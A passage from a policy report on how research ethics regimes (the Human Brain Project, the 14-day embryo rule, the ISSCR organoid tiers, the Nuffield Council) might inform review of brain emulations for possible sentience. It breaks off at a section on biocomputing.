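Consciousness was on the same map as dual use, but it never got a working group. The ethics staff studied it as a philosophical problem. In 2013 Kathinka Evers, the Uppsala philosopher who helped lead the division, said that a main challenge was to work out what simulating a brain means, including for our understanding of consciousness. She and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai later published a paper on the subject. Technology Networks' *Brain simulation raises questions*, which describes the paper, stresses that a realistic simulation can't ignore the body. This work is useful to anyone designing a review, but it doesn't assess any particular model.

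Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain and conceived the Human Brain Project, was asked at a conference whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain if it became conscious. He replied that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project, The McGill Daily reported. The project's ethics work treated those rights as a distant prospect. Stahl and colleagues classed the possibility of a simulation achieving personhood among the "more speculative" issues. The project ended in September 2023. In Guerrero's overview from that year, the group studying cognition and consciousness called artificial sentience "ethically relevant" but not directly related to its current work, and was still discussing whether anyone needed to assess it more specifically.

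Researchers on brain-inspired computing and robotics gave another reason, which they applied to ethical issues in general. They said many of their tasks were too fundamental to raise clear ethical problems, since no application was feasible during the grant and speculating beyond that period was problematic. Guerrero recognized that a discussion that begins too early has nothing concrete to work with, while one that waits for concrete concerns may come too late to help. The researchers' argument also applies poorly to sentience. Misuse requires an application, but if a model can suffer, it does so the first time somebody runs it, even if nobody ever finds a use for the results.

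Blue Brain's staff gave their reasons in the FAQ: simulating consciousness had never been a goal, and nobody knows what consciousness requires. They thought that if it depends on every atomic interaction in the brain, simulating it would probably take decades or centuries. If the basic interactions between neurons are enough, they thought modellers might start to see something that looked like consciousness, but they added that simulating consciousness "is not the same as consciousness itself".

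These answers are weaker than they look. A project can cause suffering even if that is not its aim, just as a factory can pollute a river by accident. The claim that a simulation of consciousness would not be conscious may be true, but it is one side of the dispute over functionalism, and the staff had just said that no one could answer the question. The staff were also answering a question about a model of the human brain, which they had no plans to build. They were working on a model of a mouse brain with around 100 million neurons, most of them with detailed branching shapes, and the FAQ did not discuss whether that model could feel pain.

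The BRAIN Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group doesn't seem to have taken a public position on simulated sentience. It discussed artificial intelligence in neuroscience research in August 2024, and the Initiative held a workshop in 2023 on sharing data from individual human brains. The most likely reason is that these topics were more pressing for a programme that works mostly with living brains.

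The three programmes may have been right that none of their models could suffer. Most of the Human Brain Project's work after 2016 was not an attempt to build a complete brain. But such a judgment is more useful if the reviewer records it in writing, along with the size of the model, whether it includes pain pathways and why the reviewer considers the risk negligible. A rapporteur could have written this record in an afternoon, and later reviewers could have compared larger models against it.

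### When the grant ends

In the Human Brain Project's last months, its ethics staff reported that there were "hardly any resources" to continue their work in EBRAINS, the online research infrastructure the project left behind. Some of the work has continued. EBRAINS has an Ethics and Society Committee, which published a guide to protecting personal brain data in March 2026 with the International Brain Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group. The dual-use method is still available as an EBRAINS online tool, *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*. But the guide and the tool only help people who choose to use them, whereas the project's ethics staff sent questionnaires to every task and followed up to get answers.

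The American working group has lasted longer. It met on 29 January 2026, and the next day its co-chair, the legal scholar Nita Farahany, reported to the panel that coordinates the Initiative across NIH, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Multi-Council Working Group (MCWG) Meeting* (2026). However, the Initiative's $1.5 billion from the 21st Century Cures Act ran only through the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. A standing panel that meets a few times a year is cheap enough to survive cuts that would eliminate a full-time team, but it sees much less of what happens in laboratories.

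Blue Brain's funding ended in 2024, and it had no known ethics body that could oversee later use of its work. The project had released more than 31,000 model neurons and over 120 open-source software repositories. Anyone who builds something larger from these will most likely do so now that the project has closed, under whatever oversight their own funders provide.

### Advice without a veto

Stahl and colleagues defend embedded advice by comparing it with the usual ethics committee, which approves or rejects a plan before the research starts. Such review works when everyone knows roughly what can go wrong. In new fields, problems emerge during the research, and an adviser who talks to the scientists every month is more likely to notice them than a committee that reads one application. Rainey and colleagues add that trusting the scientists let them discuss ethics candidly, and report that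 most researchers came to see ethics as more than box-ticking.

The people making this case ran the system, and they admit that they can't show how the project would have gone without it. Their best examples of success all concern data, where an institution that ignores good advice can face legal penalties. They cite the privacy-sensitive design of the project's medical software, the appointment of a data protection officer, and the terms and conditions for its online workspace, which resulted from a working group that ethics staff prompted. The project achieved much less on dual uses outside the military, where it had little more than its own opinion to guide it.

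Guerrero's overview also shows how easily people could ignore the ethics staff. Some researchers didn't know that help with ethical questions existed, and others tended to treat ethics as an afterthought. When the project introduced a new form for declaring conflicts of interest, three members of one governing body failed to supply the information despite repeated requests. A laboratory trying to finish a paper could probably ignore a recommendation to switch off a simulation too.

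If the embedded advisers had a veto, they might lose the trust that makes them useful, since few scientists would speak freely to a colleague who could shut down their project. For brain emulation, it would be better to separate advice from approval. A rapporteur inside the team could advise in confidence, while an outside reviewer, whose funding didn't depend on the project's grant, decided whether the next model could run. The reviewer wouldn't need to know what the rapporteur had heard in confidence if reviews were triggered by something the team had to declare anyway, such as the number of neurons.

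## The 14-day rule for human embryo research

The 14-day rule forbids researchers to grow a human embryo outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. It is a fixed limit, based on something easy to measure, and leaves no room for judging individual cases. Most countries that permit embryo research have adopted it. Scientists appear to have kept to it for more than 35 years, though for most of that time nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days.

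### How the clock works

The British rule requires a laboratory to end an experiment on a human embryo after 14 days or when a structure called the primitive streak appears, "whichever occurs first", in the words of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body. The 14 days start when the process of creating the embryo begins, which is usually when sperm and egg meet in a dish. Time in frozen storage does not count. No licence can extend the limit, and continuing past it is a crime.

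The primitive streak is a faint band of cells that forms at around two weeks on the embryo, which until then is a flat disc. It fixes which end will be the head, and cells begin to move inward through it to form the layers that later become organs.

The committee that recommended the British rule had two moral considerations, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). One was individuation, the emergence of a definite single human being. Until the primitive streak appears, an embryo can still split into identical twins, so it is unclear whether it is one individual or potentially two. The other was sentience. A 14-day embryo has no nerve cells, so it has no means of feeling pain.

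The argument from sentience is stronger than the one from twinning, because it is hard to see why an embryo should matter less if it might become two people instead of one. An embryo this young has no nervous system, which is a good reason to think it can't suffer. The limit also leaves a wide margin for error, because nerve tissue only starts to form a few days later and pain requires far more than that.

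### From the 1979 board to the 1990 Act

The Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. It chose 14 days because an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb by then. The board endorsed embryo research in principle, but its charter expired before it had approved any projects. Federal rules still required its approval, so the government couldn't fund such research until Congress repealed the requirement in 1993, as Kheriaty, an opponent of embryo research, recounts in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. The result was a funding ban that nobody had voted for, while privately funded laboratories faced no federal review. Funding for brain emulation research could be blocked in the same way if its review panel lapsed and the rules didn't specify who decides in the panel's absence.

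Britain set up its own committee in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its chair, the philosopher Mary Warnock, steered it away from the question of when life begins and towards the question of how it is right to treat an embryo. In 1984 the committee concluded that embryos deserve some, but not absolute, protection in law. It did not claim that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14.

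The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested a limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form. Warnock defended 14 days partly on practical grounds. A clear limit was necessary, she said, and "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). She also denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily. These remarks are compatible because the moral reasons pointed to a range of a few days, and the committee needed one number within it that an inspector could check.

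Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created a regulator to license the research. People who think an embryo has full moral status from conception still object to research at any point in the 14 days, while those who think it matters no more than other human cells see no reason to stop there. But both groups know exactly what the law permits, and they have been able to live with the compromise despite disagreeing about what an embryo is.

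### Did it last because nobody could break it?

When Parliament passed the Act, laboratories could keep human embryos alive for only five or six days. The rule therefore did not restrict scientists' research for a quarter of a century, so their compliance in those years is no evidence that it worked.

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported a way to grow human embryos outside the womb almost to the 14-day limit, when they destroyed them. The Nuffield Council thinks laboratories have probably been able to go past 14 days ever since. Teams in China have kept monkey embryos alive in culture for more than three weeks, which supports this view.

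The United States has no federal law that would have prevented the New York team from going further. Since 1996, Congress has only barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. The team stopped because of a professional norm, which the main society of stem cell scientists had written into its guidelines.

No laboratory seems to have reported breaking the limit since then, and no legislature appears to have lengthened it. A secret breach is possible, but a scientist would gain little from results they could never publish. The rule still restricts most researchers very little. In a recent Cambridge study of a gene that embryos need to form the cells of the future body, the team stopped after six and a half days at most, according to RMF24's *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu*. Only a handful of groups work near the limit. So the claim that the rule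 lasted because nobody could break it is true up to 2016. The ten years since are modest evidence that a fixed limit can hold once researchers are able to break it, at least in a small field whose members depend on journals and public trust.

The early history of the 14-day rule is the more encouraging part for brain emulation. No mouse emulation exists, so a limit on them would not disrupt anyone's work today. People may also find it easier to agree on a rule before anyone's career depends on breaking it.

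### The argument over 28 days

Pressure to change the rule grew soon after it began to constrain research. In 2017 a Nuffield Council workshop found no strong reason to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. But in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) revised its professional guidelines, taking growth beyond 14 days off the list of forbidden activities. It called for public discussion first. If a country's public broadly supported longer experiments and its laws allowed them, specialist reviewers could then consider whether a particular project justified the extra time. This in effect replaced a fixed limit with case-by-case review. The change had no legal force in Britain, but the guidelines had been the main barrier in places without a statute.

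Most other proposals would keep a fixed limit but extend it to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended this in 2023, and the British regulator did the same in 2024. De Los Angeles and colleagues set out a road map to a 28-day limit in *Nature* in 2025.

Supporters of extending the limit want to study the period between day 14 and about day 28, which they call the black box of human development. Laboratories have to destroy their embryos at 14 days, and tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available only from about day 28, in limited amounts. During this period the embryo forms its first tissues and starts to form its organs. Research on it might explain some miscarriages, make IVF safer, and help doctors prevent heart defects and spina bifida.

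The proposed 28-day limit also has a new biological marker, the closing of the neural tube, which normally finishes at about day 28. The tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord, starts as a groove whose edges fold over and seal. Spina bifida results when part of it stays open. A 28-day limit would let scientists watch nearly the whole process of closure.

However, extending the limit to 28 days would also weaken the original argument about sentience. An embryo has no nervous system at 14 days, but at 28 days it has the outline of one, and supporters have to argue that this outline can't feel anything. They are very probably right, since the connections that could carry a pain signal to a working brain form much later, but this requires a judgement about how much nervous system is enough, which the 14-day limit avoided. Using neural tube closure as the marker also has a practical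 flaw. The tube never closes completely in an embryo with spina bifida, so a rule based on closure alone would never stop the experiments that scientists most want to do, and a limit in days would still be needed.

Not all opponents of an extension object to embryo research. Some think the change is premature, because scientists have been able to study the second week only since 2016 and still have plenty to learn from it. Another doubt is that an embryo grown in a dish for a month may not develop as it would in a womb, so the results could mislead. The Nuffield Council cites several sources on this point, including Blackshaw and Rodger, who argued against an extension in 2021. There is also a concern about public trust, because if the limit moves as soon as scientists can reach it, people may reasonably expect a 28-day limit to move in the same way.

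The scientific objections are sensible, but experiments could settle them only by going past the limit. A small number of closely reviewed projects might show whether culturing embryos for longer is worthwhile. The objection about trust is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a proposal to raise a limit on emulations in the year the first laboratory reaches it.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a large review of the rule with funding from Wellcome, a medical research charity. According to its *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, the council planned community conversations with about 200 people and a Citizens' Summit of around 100 more, who would discuss whether to keep, change or abolish the limit but not vote on it. The council intends to map the options for the government without recommending one. In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, it promised a final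 report by mid-2026. By April it was planning to publish in the autumn, according to the minutes of its *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026). It does not appear to have published the report by 4 December 2026.

### The Dutch law of November 2026

The Netherlands has meanwhile relaxed a different restriction. On 10 November 2026, its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos specifically for research (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). The lower house had passed the bill 90 to 59 in December 2025.

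Dutch researchers could previously use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, with the donors' consent. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprueba la creación de embriones humanos para la investigación científica* (2026) explains that those embryos are already too old to study the first hours after fertilisation. The new law lets scientists create embryos and study them from fertilisation, but they must still stop at 14 days. They may not place the embryos in a womb, and reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes remain illegal.

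Each project also needs approval from the CCMO, the country's central committee for research on people. The committee asks whether the research is scientifically necessary, whether it could reasonably produce new insights, and whether the benefits are in proportion to what the researchers propose to do. The bill's sponsors told the Eerste Kamer, the Senate, that the committee also asks whether a less drastic method would be enough. The Dutch system therefore combines a fixed 14-day limit, which the committee can't waive, with case-by-case review, under which it can reject even a three-day experiment. The dispute over revising the 14-day rule tends to treat these two approaches as opposed.

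The Christian parties SGP and ChristenUnie opposed the law as a violation of the sanctity of life. A senator from the radical-right PVV called it morally unacceptable to create embryos only to destroy them after the research, according to Infostart's *A holland parlament jóváhagyta az emberi embriók kutatási célú létrehozását* (2026). Critics also fear that the law will lead to "designer babies", although it bans heritable changes and implantation to prevent this.

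The sponsors did not adopt the Health Council's proposed 28-day limit. The bill had a majority of three in the Senate, so a longer limit might well have led to its defeat. Keeping the old limit probably reassured some of the members who voted for the bill.

The ban they ended was formally temporary. When the Dutch Embryo Act took effect in 2002, the plan was to decide within five years whether to lift the ban on creating research embryos. Three official evaluations recommended lifting it, according to a memorandum in the papers of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), but it lasted about 24 years. Review dates are common in proposals for regulating new technology, including proposals to start with strict rules and relax them later. The Dutch case suggests that a review date achieves little unless something happens automatically when it passes, such as the restriction expiring.

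### Embryo models and the missing day zero

Stem cell-based embryo models have exposed a different weakness in the 14-day rule, because there is no obvious day on which to start counting. Scientists make these models without sperm or egg, by prompting human stem cells to organise themselves as an early embryo does, so no fertilisation takes place.

Counting days from the start of the experiment can understate how developed an embryo model is. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that, after eight days, resembled an embryo of about 14 days, because the stem cells had organised themselves into something like an embryo already about a week old. A laboratory might one day build a model that starts at a still later stage, so the British rule's 14-day limit would come too late. It might also build one that develops nerve tissue without ever forming a primitive streak,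 so the rule's other limit would never apply.

British courts have faced a similar gap before. The 1990 Act originally described an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. In 2001 a campaign group persuaded the High Court that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the law. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 2003 that the Act did cover them, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos however they were made. Parliament later amended the Act so that the 14 days start when the process of creating the embryo begins. A cloned embryo is still an embryo, but an embryo model may be only a rough imitation of one, and models remain outside the British rules.

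Australia has the opposite problem, because its law also treats anything with a human genome as an embryo if it begins organised development by a route other than fertilisation and could reach the primitive streak stage. Regulators there have treated some models as embryos, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that this has effectively halted the research. The council recommends that Britain define models separately from embryos, make it illegal to implant them, and trial lighter forms of oversight. For now British researchers have a voluntary code, published in 2024 by the university research network Cambridge Reproduction and the charity Progress Educational Trust. The council doubts that voluntary rules will be enough in the long run, particularly if someone grows a model that can feel pain.

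The ISSCR updated its guidelines in 2025 and dropped the distinction between models of the whole embryo and models of part of it. Every three-dimensional model now needs a clear scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. The society forbids scientists to put a model into a womb or to grow one to the point where it might survive as a baby. It set no common limit in days. Each team proposes an endpoint, and its reviewers decide whether that is acceptable.

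This suits models that develop on different timetables, but it gives up the main advantage of the old rule. An outsider who hears that a laboratory has kept an embryo for 16 days knows that it has broken the limit. An outsider who hears the same about an embryo model would have to find out what that team had promised its reviewers. The question of what reviewers should look for is also still open. In September 2026 Naomi Moris and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for this research, which Starr (2026) introduced under the title *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*

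### A clock for software

An emulation has no fertilisation either, and a 14-day limit copied into software would be easy to evade. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulated mouse would live through 14 days in about 20 minutes. A team could also pause the program on day 13, or run a thousand copies for 13 days each, which would add up to more than 35 years of mouse life without any copy reaching the limit.

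Careful drafting would deal with most of this. British law already excludes the time an embryo spends frozen, and a limit for emulations could likewise exclude pauses and count total simulated time across all copies, like the limit on painful runs suggested under the three Rs. The more serious difficulty is that running time doesn't indicate an emulation's development the way age indicates an embryo's. Every embryo starts as a single cell and develops on roughly the same schedule, which nobody knows how to speed up much, so its age is a good proxy for whether it has a nervous system. An emulation of an adult mouse has its complete nervous system from the start. If it can feel pain at all, it could be in pain within the first simulated second, so a limit of 14 days, or even one day, would come too late to prevent this.

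A team builds an emulation by adding neurons, cell types and a simulated body, and this is the closest equivalent to an embryo's development. But the team controls the order and pace. It could leave out the pain pathways for three years and then add them in one afternoon. An embryologist can wait until day 14 and then stop, but a reviewer of emulations would have to decide whether to allow each larger model before it first runs.

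Only some of the reasons for the 14-day limit apply to brain emulation. If protection depended on individuation, a mouse emulation would never qualify, because anyone with the file could copy it. But copying an emulated mouse in pain doesn't make the pain matter less, and may double it. The argument from sentience does apply, and so does Warnock's way of using it. Her committee chose a point well before an embryo begins to feel, which people could identify without settling the philosophical questions, rather than trying to find the day when feeling begins.

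Pairing a number with a marker would also be useful. A gate could apply to any emulation that exceeds a certain number of neurons or has a working pain pathway, whichever comes first. The number would catch a large model whose pain pathways reviewers had failed to recognise, much as a limit in days would catch an embryo whose neural tube never closed.

Anyone drafting a review gate would also have to define an emulation. If the definition requires wiring from a real animal's connectome, a team could avoid review by training an artificial network to organise itself like a mouse brain, just as embryo models avoid a 14-day limit counted from fertilisation. If the definition covers anything that might develop brain-like activity, it could stop much harmless computing, as Australia's definition of an embryo stopped harmless work on embryo models.

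## Tiered review of human neural organoids

A neural organoid is a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, usually to study brain development or disease. The 14-day rule doesn't apply to organoids, and laboratories have kept some alive for five years. The main professional guidelines instead sort research into tiers, from exempt to prohibited, and put almost all organoid work in the lowest tier. Organoids are a closer parallel to brain emulations than embryos are, because researchers can add complexity one piece at a time and the main moral worry is that the result might come to feel pain.

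A typical organoid is the size of a lentil and contains several million brain cells, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' May 2026 report, *Neural organoids*. That is far more brain cells than a fruit fly has, but they are far less organised. An organoid has no working blood vessels, so the cells in the middle starve once it grows beyond a few millimetres. Most organoids resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception. To study how regions of the brain interact, researchers fuse two or more organoids into an assembloid.

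### The ISSCR's categories

The tiers come from the ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), part of the same guidelines that no longer prohibit growing embryos past 14 days.

| Category | What it requires | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Ordinary laboratory oversight only | Organoids in culture; human stem cells transplanted into animals after birth, with review by an animal committee |
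| 1B | A report to a specialised committee | Animal embryos with added human stem cells, kept in a dish |
| 2 | The specialised committee's approval before work starts | Human embryos; embryo models; human stem cells put into an animal fetus |
| 3A | No work for now | Starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited human embryo |
| 3B | No work at all | Reproductive cloning; putting a human embryo into an animal's womb |

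The specialised committee has to include scientists, ethicists, people who know the local law, and community members who don't work for the institution. It can advise a team on which category its project belongs in. But the guidelines only encourage researchers to ask whether their work is exempt, so a team that feels sure it is may never contact the committee.

The society exempts organoids because it sees no biological evidence of "consciousness or pain perception" in them. It adds that researchers should be aware of ethical issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as teams join several together. That judgement is from 2021, and the latest update changed only the sections on embryo models (ISSCR, 2025).

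A team that wants to grow an embryo model must now propose an endpoint, explain why a simpler model wouldn't be enough, and report regularly to the committee. A team that keeps a cortical organoid alive for five years has to do none of this, even though its organoid contains active neurons and a young embryo model may contain none. The society evidently built its categories around embryos and reproduction, and included sentience only as a caution.

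### One assembloid through the tiers

In 2025 a team described an assembloid that models the pathway that carries touch and pain signals to the brain. It is made from four organoids, which represent the sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus (which relays sensory signals) and the cortex. Suppose another laboratory wants to build the same assembloid and then extend it.

The work starts with skin cells from a donor. A research committee with some expertise in stem cells should check how the laboratory obtained them and whether the donor consented. Turning the skin cells into stem cells, growing the four organoids and fusing them are all Category 1A, although the society mentions fusion in its caution. The assembloid would stay in 1A even if the laboratory added a fifth region, kept it alive for three years, or stimulated the sensory end with a chemical that would hurt a person.

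Next, the laboratory transplants the assembloid into the brain of a newborn rat. Researchers who did this with simpler organoids in 2022 found that the human tissue connected to the rat's blood vessels and neurons, and that its activity could influence the rat's behaviour. The ISSCR still places such work in 1A, its exempt category, but an animal research committee must review the project with help from someone who knows stem cell or developmental biology. The laboratory should first establish how normal rats behave, run a small pilot study and keep reporting what it sees. The committee can change the experiment while it is under way or withdraw animals from it.

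If the laboratory wanted to use a rat fetus instead, it would probably need approval under Category 2. Even this is debatable, because the category covers stem cells and their derivatives "with broad potential", and a mature neuron can't turn into anything else. Approved projects must proceed in stages, pausing at set points to check how far the human cells have spread. Category 3 contains no organoid work.

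An organoid in a dish therefore stays in the same tier, however large or old it gets. The project moves up only when researchers put the tissue into an animal, and the animal's stage of development then determines the category. An equivalent rule for brain emulation would apply only once somebody connected the software to a living body, a connection most emulations would never need.

### What the National Academies left open

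In the United States, the National Institutes of Health and the Dana Foundation funded a study of similar questions, the National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021). One question for its committee was how large or complex an organoid would have to be to attain human awareness. The sponsors wanted findings but not recommendations, so the committee made none.

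The committee thought organoids were extremely unlikely, in the foreseeable future, to have anything that scientists would recognise as awareness, emotion or pain. Organoids seemed to have no more moral standing than other human nerve tissue in a dish. The committee saw no need for additional oversight unless organoids became "significantly more complex", but it did not specify what size, age or structure would meet that description.

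Such a threshold would be hard to set because, as the committee noted, most methods of assessing consciousness and pain depend on watching a whole animal. Researchers can record an organoid's electrical activity, but the committee did not think this was enough to show whether the organoid was conscious or in pain. The committee was more hopeful about transplants, because veterinarians and experts on animal behaviour can compare a rat that has human tissue in its brain with one that doesn't. An animal care committee would have the same difficulty assessing consciousness and pain in an emulation that had no simulated body.

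The National Academies' *Findings of the Committee* states that the moral standing of organoids would have to be revisited regularly as scientists made them more complex. It adds that more complex organoids and transplants into primates would benefit from a national discussion that went beyond the review of single projects. Yet the committee found that no national body in the United States was responsible for reviewing emerging science in key areas or assessing its implications for ethics and regulation. The case for leaving organoids alone thus depended on monitoring that nobody was assigned to do. WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* reports that scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists who met in Northern California in 2025 were still asking who, if anyone, should regulate the research.

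### The gap in British law

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics considered the question five years after the National Academies and reached much the same view of current organoids. The law professor Emily Jackson chaired its eight-member working group. The group included Madeline Lancaster, lead author on the 2013 paper that introduced neural organoids, and any new rules would affect her own work.

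The council found that no British law or regulator covers organoids themselves. In most of the UK, the Human Tissue Act 2004 controls the storage and use of human cells for research, but it excludes material created outside the body. The Act therefore covers a donor's skin sample but not the stem cells a laboratory makes from it, or any organoid grown from those cells.

Organoids made from embryonic stem cells face different oversight. The embryo regulator's authority ends once a laboratory has taken the embryo apart and created a stem cell line. Projects using that line then go to the steering committee of the UK Stem Cell Bank, whose code of practice is voluntary. The committee does not review organoids made from reprogrammed skin cells, so two nearly identical organoids can face different review depending on where their cells came from. Animal research law similarly covers a mouse but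 not its emulation.

Even so, the council thinks a law on organoids would be premature. Organoids lack the biological complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience, and the council regards them as models of parts of the brain, not as brains. It also worries that Parliament works too slowly, and that a law written for one technology could be out of date within a few years or miss a closely related technology that raises the same problems. The council would like ministers to prepare options now, such as criteria for quickly bringing several biotechnologies under regulation once there is evidence of a need. Software isn't obviously a biotechnology, so even a flexible law could miss emulations unless its drafters had them in mind.

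### Features that might signal sentience

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics accepts that scientists don't agree on any hallmark of sentience. Researchers have seen organoids form networks, fire spontaneously and respond to light when joined to retinal tissue. At least one team has also reported oscillations, rhythmic activity found in the working brains of animals from flies to humans. The council treats these observations as reasons for concern, but well short of proof that organoids are sentient.

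It therefore wants guidance that tells ethics committees, funders and tissue banks what to look out for. As a starting point, it suggests three things that could make sentience more likely or more worth checking for:

- The model itself might have biological complexity comparable to that of a human or a protected animal.
- The laboratory might connect it to a computer or other tissue so that it can interact with the outside world, or implant it in an animal at a sensitive stage of development.
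- The experiment might aim to enhance cognition or replicate responses to pain.

A model with such features might be what the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a "sentience candidate". Finding one would mean that someone should examine the research more closely, but not that it was unethical or had to stop.

The council's precedent is a review of crabs, octopuses and their relatives, which used eight criteria, some concerning the nervous system and others behaviour, to judge the evidence that these animals are sentient. The review influenced a British law that now recognises them as sentient. Organoids barely behave, so only part of that method could apply to them. The council also mentions two proposals by other writers. One would bring organoids under animal research law, and the other would regulate them by the age of the fetus they resemble. An age limit would be easy to state, but an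 organoid's cells can be as mature as those in a fetal brain while the organoid lacks most of that brain's regions.

The four-part assembloid shows what such guidance would add. It is exempt under the ISSCR's categories, but it combines several regions and models a pain pathway, so a committee using the council's list would probably want to discuss it. The committee might well decide within an hour that the assembloid can't feel anything, but it would then have a written reason that a later committee could consult when someone proposed a model with six regions.

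It is unclear how much force the list would have. The council says that these features could prompt extra "mandatory ethical review", but it recommends only guidance, which is mandatory only if somebody with power over researchers insists on it. This may be why the council wants funders, tissue banks, regulators and journal editors to write the guidance together. Funders can refuse grants and editors can reject papers. Companies are harder to hold to the guidance, and the council notes that they do a growing share of organoid research and may have no established ethics review.

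### A log of every project

British researchers don't have to register basic research with their institution, so a university may not know how many of its laboratories grow organoids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that every institution, academic or commercial, require its researchers to log all organoid projects. If an unexpected result changes a team's plans, the team should update its entry.

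The council also sees a strong case for a national register, but it couldn't find an organisation to run one. Without a new law, nobody could compel laboratories to submit their data, so whoever ran the register would have to pay for it and rely on laboratories to contribute voluntarily. The council instead recommended that tissue banks, institutions, funders and regulators meet to discuss what data they could collect.

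This is less than the council's own argument requires. The council opposes passing a law now because it expects somebody to keep the question under review, and that reviewer needs to know what laboratories are building. A hundred separate university logs would help only if someone read them together. Brain emulation is a small enough field that a single funder could probably keep a useful register of the large projects.

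### When an organoid does something unexpected

Suppose that after two years in culture, the four-part assembloid begins to produce slow waves across all its regions, and activity in its pain pathway continues for hours after stimulation stops. Neither change would prove that it feels anything, but a careful researcher would still want advice. The next step would depend on which rules the laboratory followed.

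The Nuffield Council on Bioethics knows of only one set of guidelines written specifically for organoid research, which a Chinese national ethics committee published in April 2025. The guidelines call for specialised review committees, and for researchers to use several methods to watch for signs of emerging consciousness. One method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity, and researchers are supposed to check the results against other biological markers. According to an English-language commentary, the guidelines set no numerical thresholds. A Chinese committee could therefore have two years of recordings from the assembloid without an agreed level at which to act on them.

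| Source | Surprise in a dish | Surprise in an animal |
|---|---|---|
| ISSCR | No duty to report; the team may ask a committee for advice | The team reports it to the animal committee, which can change the experiment or withdraw the animal |
| National Academies | No recommendation; recordings can't show whether an organoid feels pain | No recommendation; possible safeguards include pilot studies followed by re-evaluation |
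| Nuffield Council on Bioethics | The team updates its log if its plans change; a listed feature leads to closer ethical scrutiny | The same, on top of the licence that animal law requires |
| Chinese guidelines | The team keeps monitoring; no threshold for action | Limits on mixing human and animal cells, without numbers |

None of these would make the laboratory stop work on an organoid in a dish while a committee deliberated. Stopping would also be awkward, because the organoid keeps maturing in its incubator, and destroying it would destroy the evidence.

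Emulations are easier to stop than organoids. A team can save the state of an emulated mouse, switch it off and resume months later without losing anything, so a rule that required a pause after any listed surprise would do little more than delay the project. But reviewers who want to study what happened may have to run the emulation again, and if it was in pain the first time, it could be in pain again. Detailed recordings from the first run would often make a second one unnecessary, so reviewers should ask for them before the project starts.

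### Is it too early?

Some scientists think talk of sentience in organoids does more harm than good. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, they argue that such terms have no scientific support and mislead the public. Others fear that exaggerated claims could provoke a backlash and lead to rules broad enough to delay unrelated organoid research. The complaint about hype has some basis. When researchers grew organoids with light-sensitive structures, *New Scientist* called them a "tiny human brain" that could "see" light in its headline. A committee set up to look for sentience might strengthen the impression that some organoids are sentient.

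Delay could also hurt patients. Researchers used assembloids to study Timothy syndrome, a rare and serious genetic condition. They saw that neurons did not move to their proper places as the tissue developed, which nobody could have watched in a womb. They then found a drug that restored normal movement in the assembloids, and it is now in animal safety tests ahead of clinical trials. If every assembloid had needed a specialised committee's approval, the drug might have taken longer to find, even though the committee would almost certainly have concluded each time that the tissue felt nothing.

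The council answers that waiting is risky too, because politicians might rush through a bad law if a laboratory alarmed the public while no rules were in place. This is plausible, but the council gives no example from organoid research. Australia's treatment of embryo models shows that a broad existing law can stop research as effectively as a hasty one. That is a good reason to delay legislation, as the council advises, but not to avoid keeping records. A log entry might take a researcher an hour, and it can list the number of regions and the tissue's age and connections without using the word "sentience". Hype about organoids has come largely from headlines and scientists' own wording, and a plain record of what laboratories have built might help correct it.

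Critics of early review are therefore right to oppose full committee approval for ordinary organoids, but wrong to oppose record-keeping. The ISSCR already has a suitable intermediate tier, Category 1B, in which a team tells the committee what it is doing but doesn't normally need permission. The society says these reports help identify work that may need full review later. The ISSCR could move assembloids with, say, four or more regions from 1A to 1B. Their makers would fill in a form, and committees would learn about the most complex models before publication.

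Emulations of flies and other small animals could start in a similar tier. A team would report the basic facts about its model and could then continue without waiting for an answer. The rule would have to state exactly which models it covers, because the team itself would decide whether to report.

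## Computing with living neurons as a test of staged review

Biocomputing uses living neurons to process information. Researchers connect the cells to games and robots, train them with electrical feedback, and in some cases rent or sell them to customers. No regulator or committee appears to have checked any of these systems for signs that the cells might suffer. They very probably can't, but an emulated mouse could also go from laboratory model to commercial product, and the same lack of review would be much more worrying for a detailed emulation.

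### Teaching cells to play Pong

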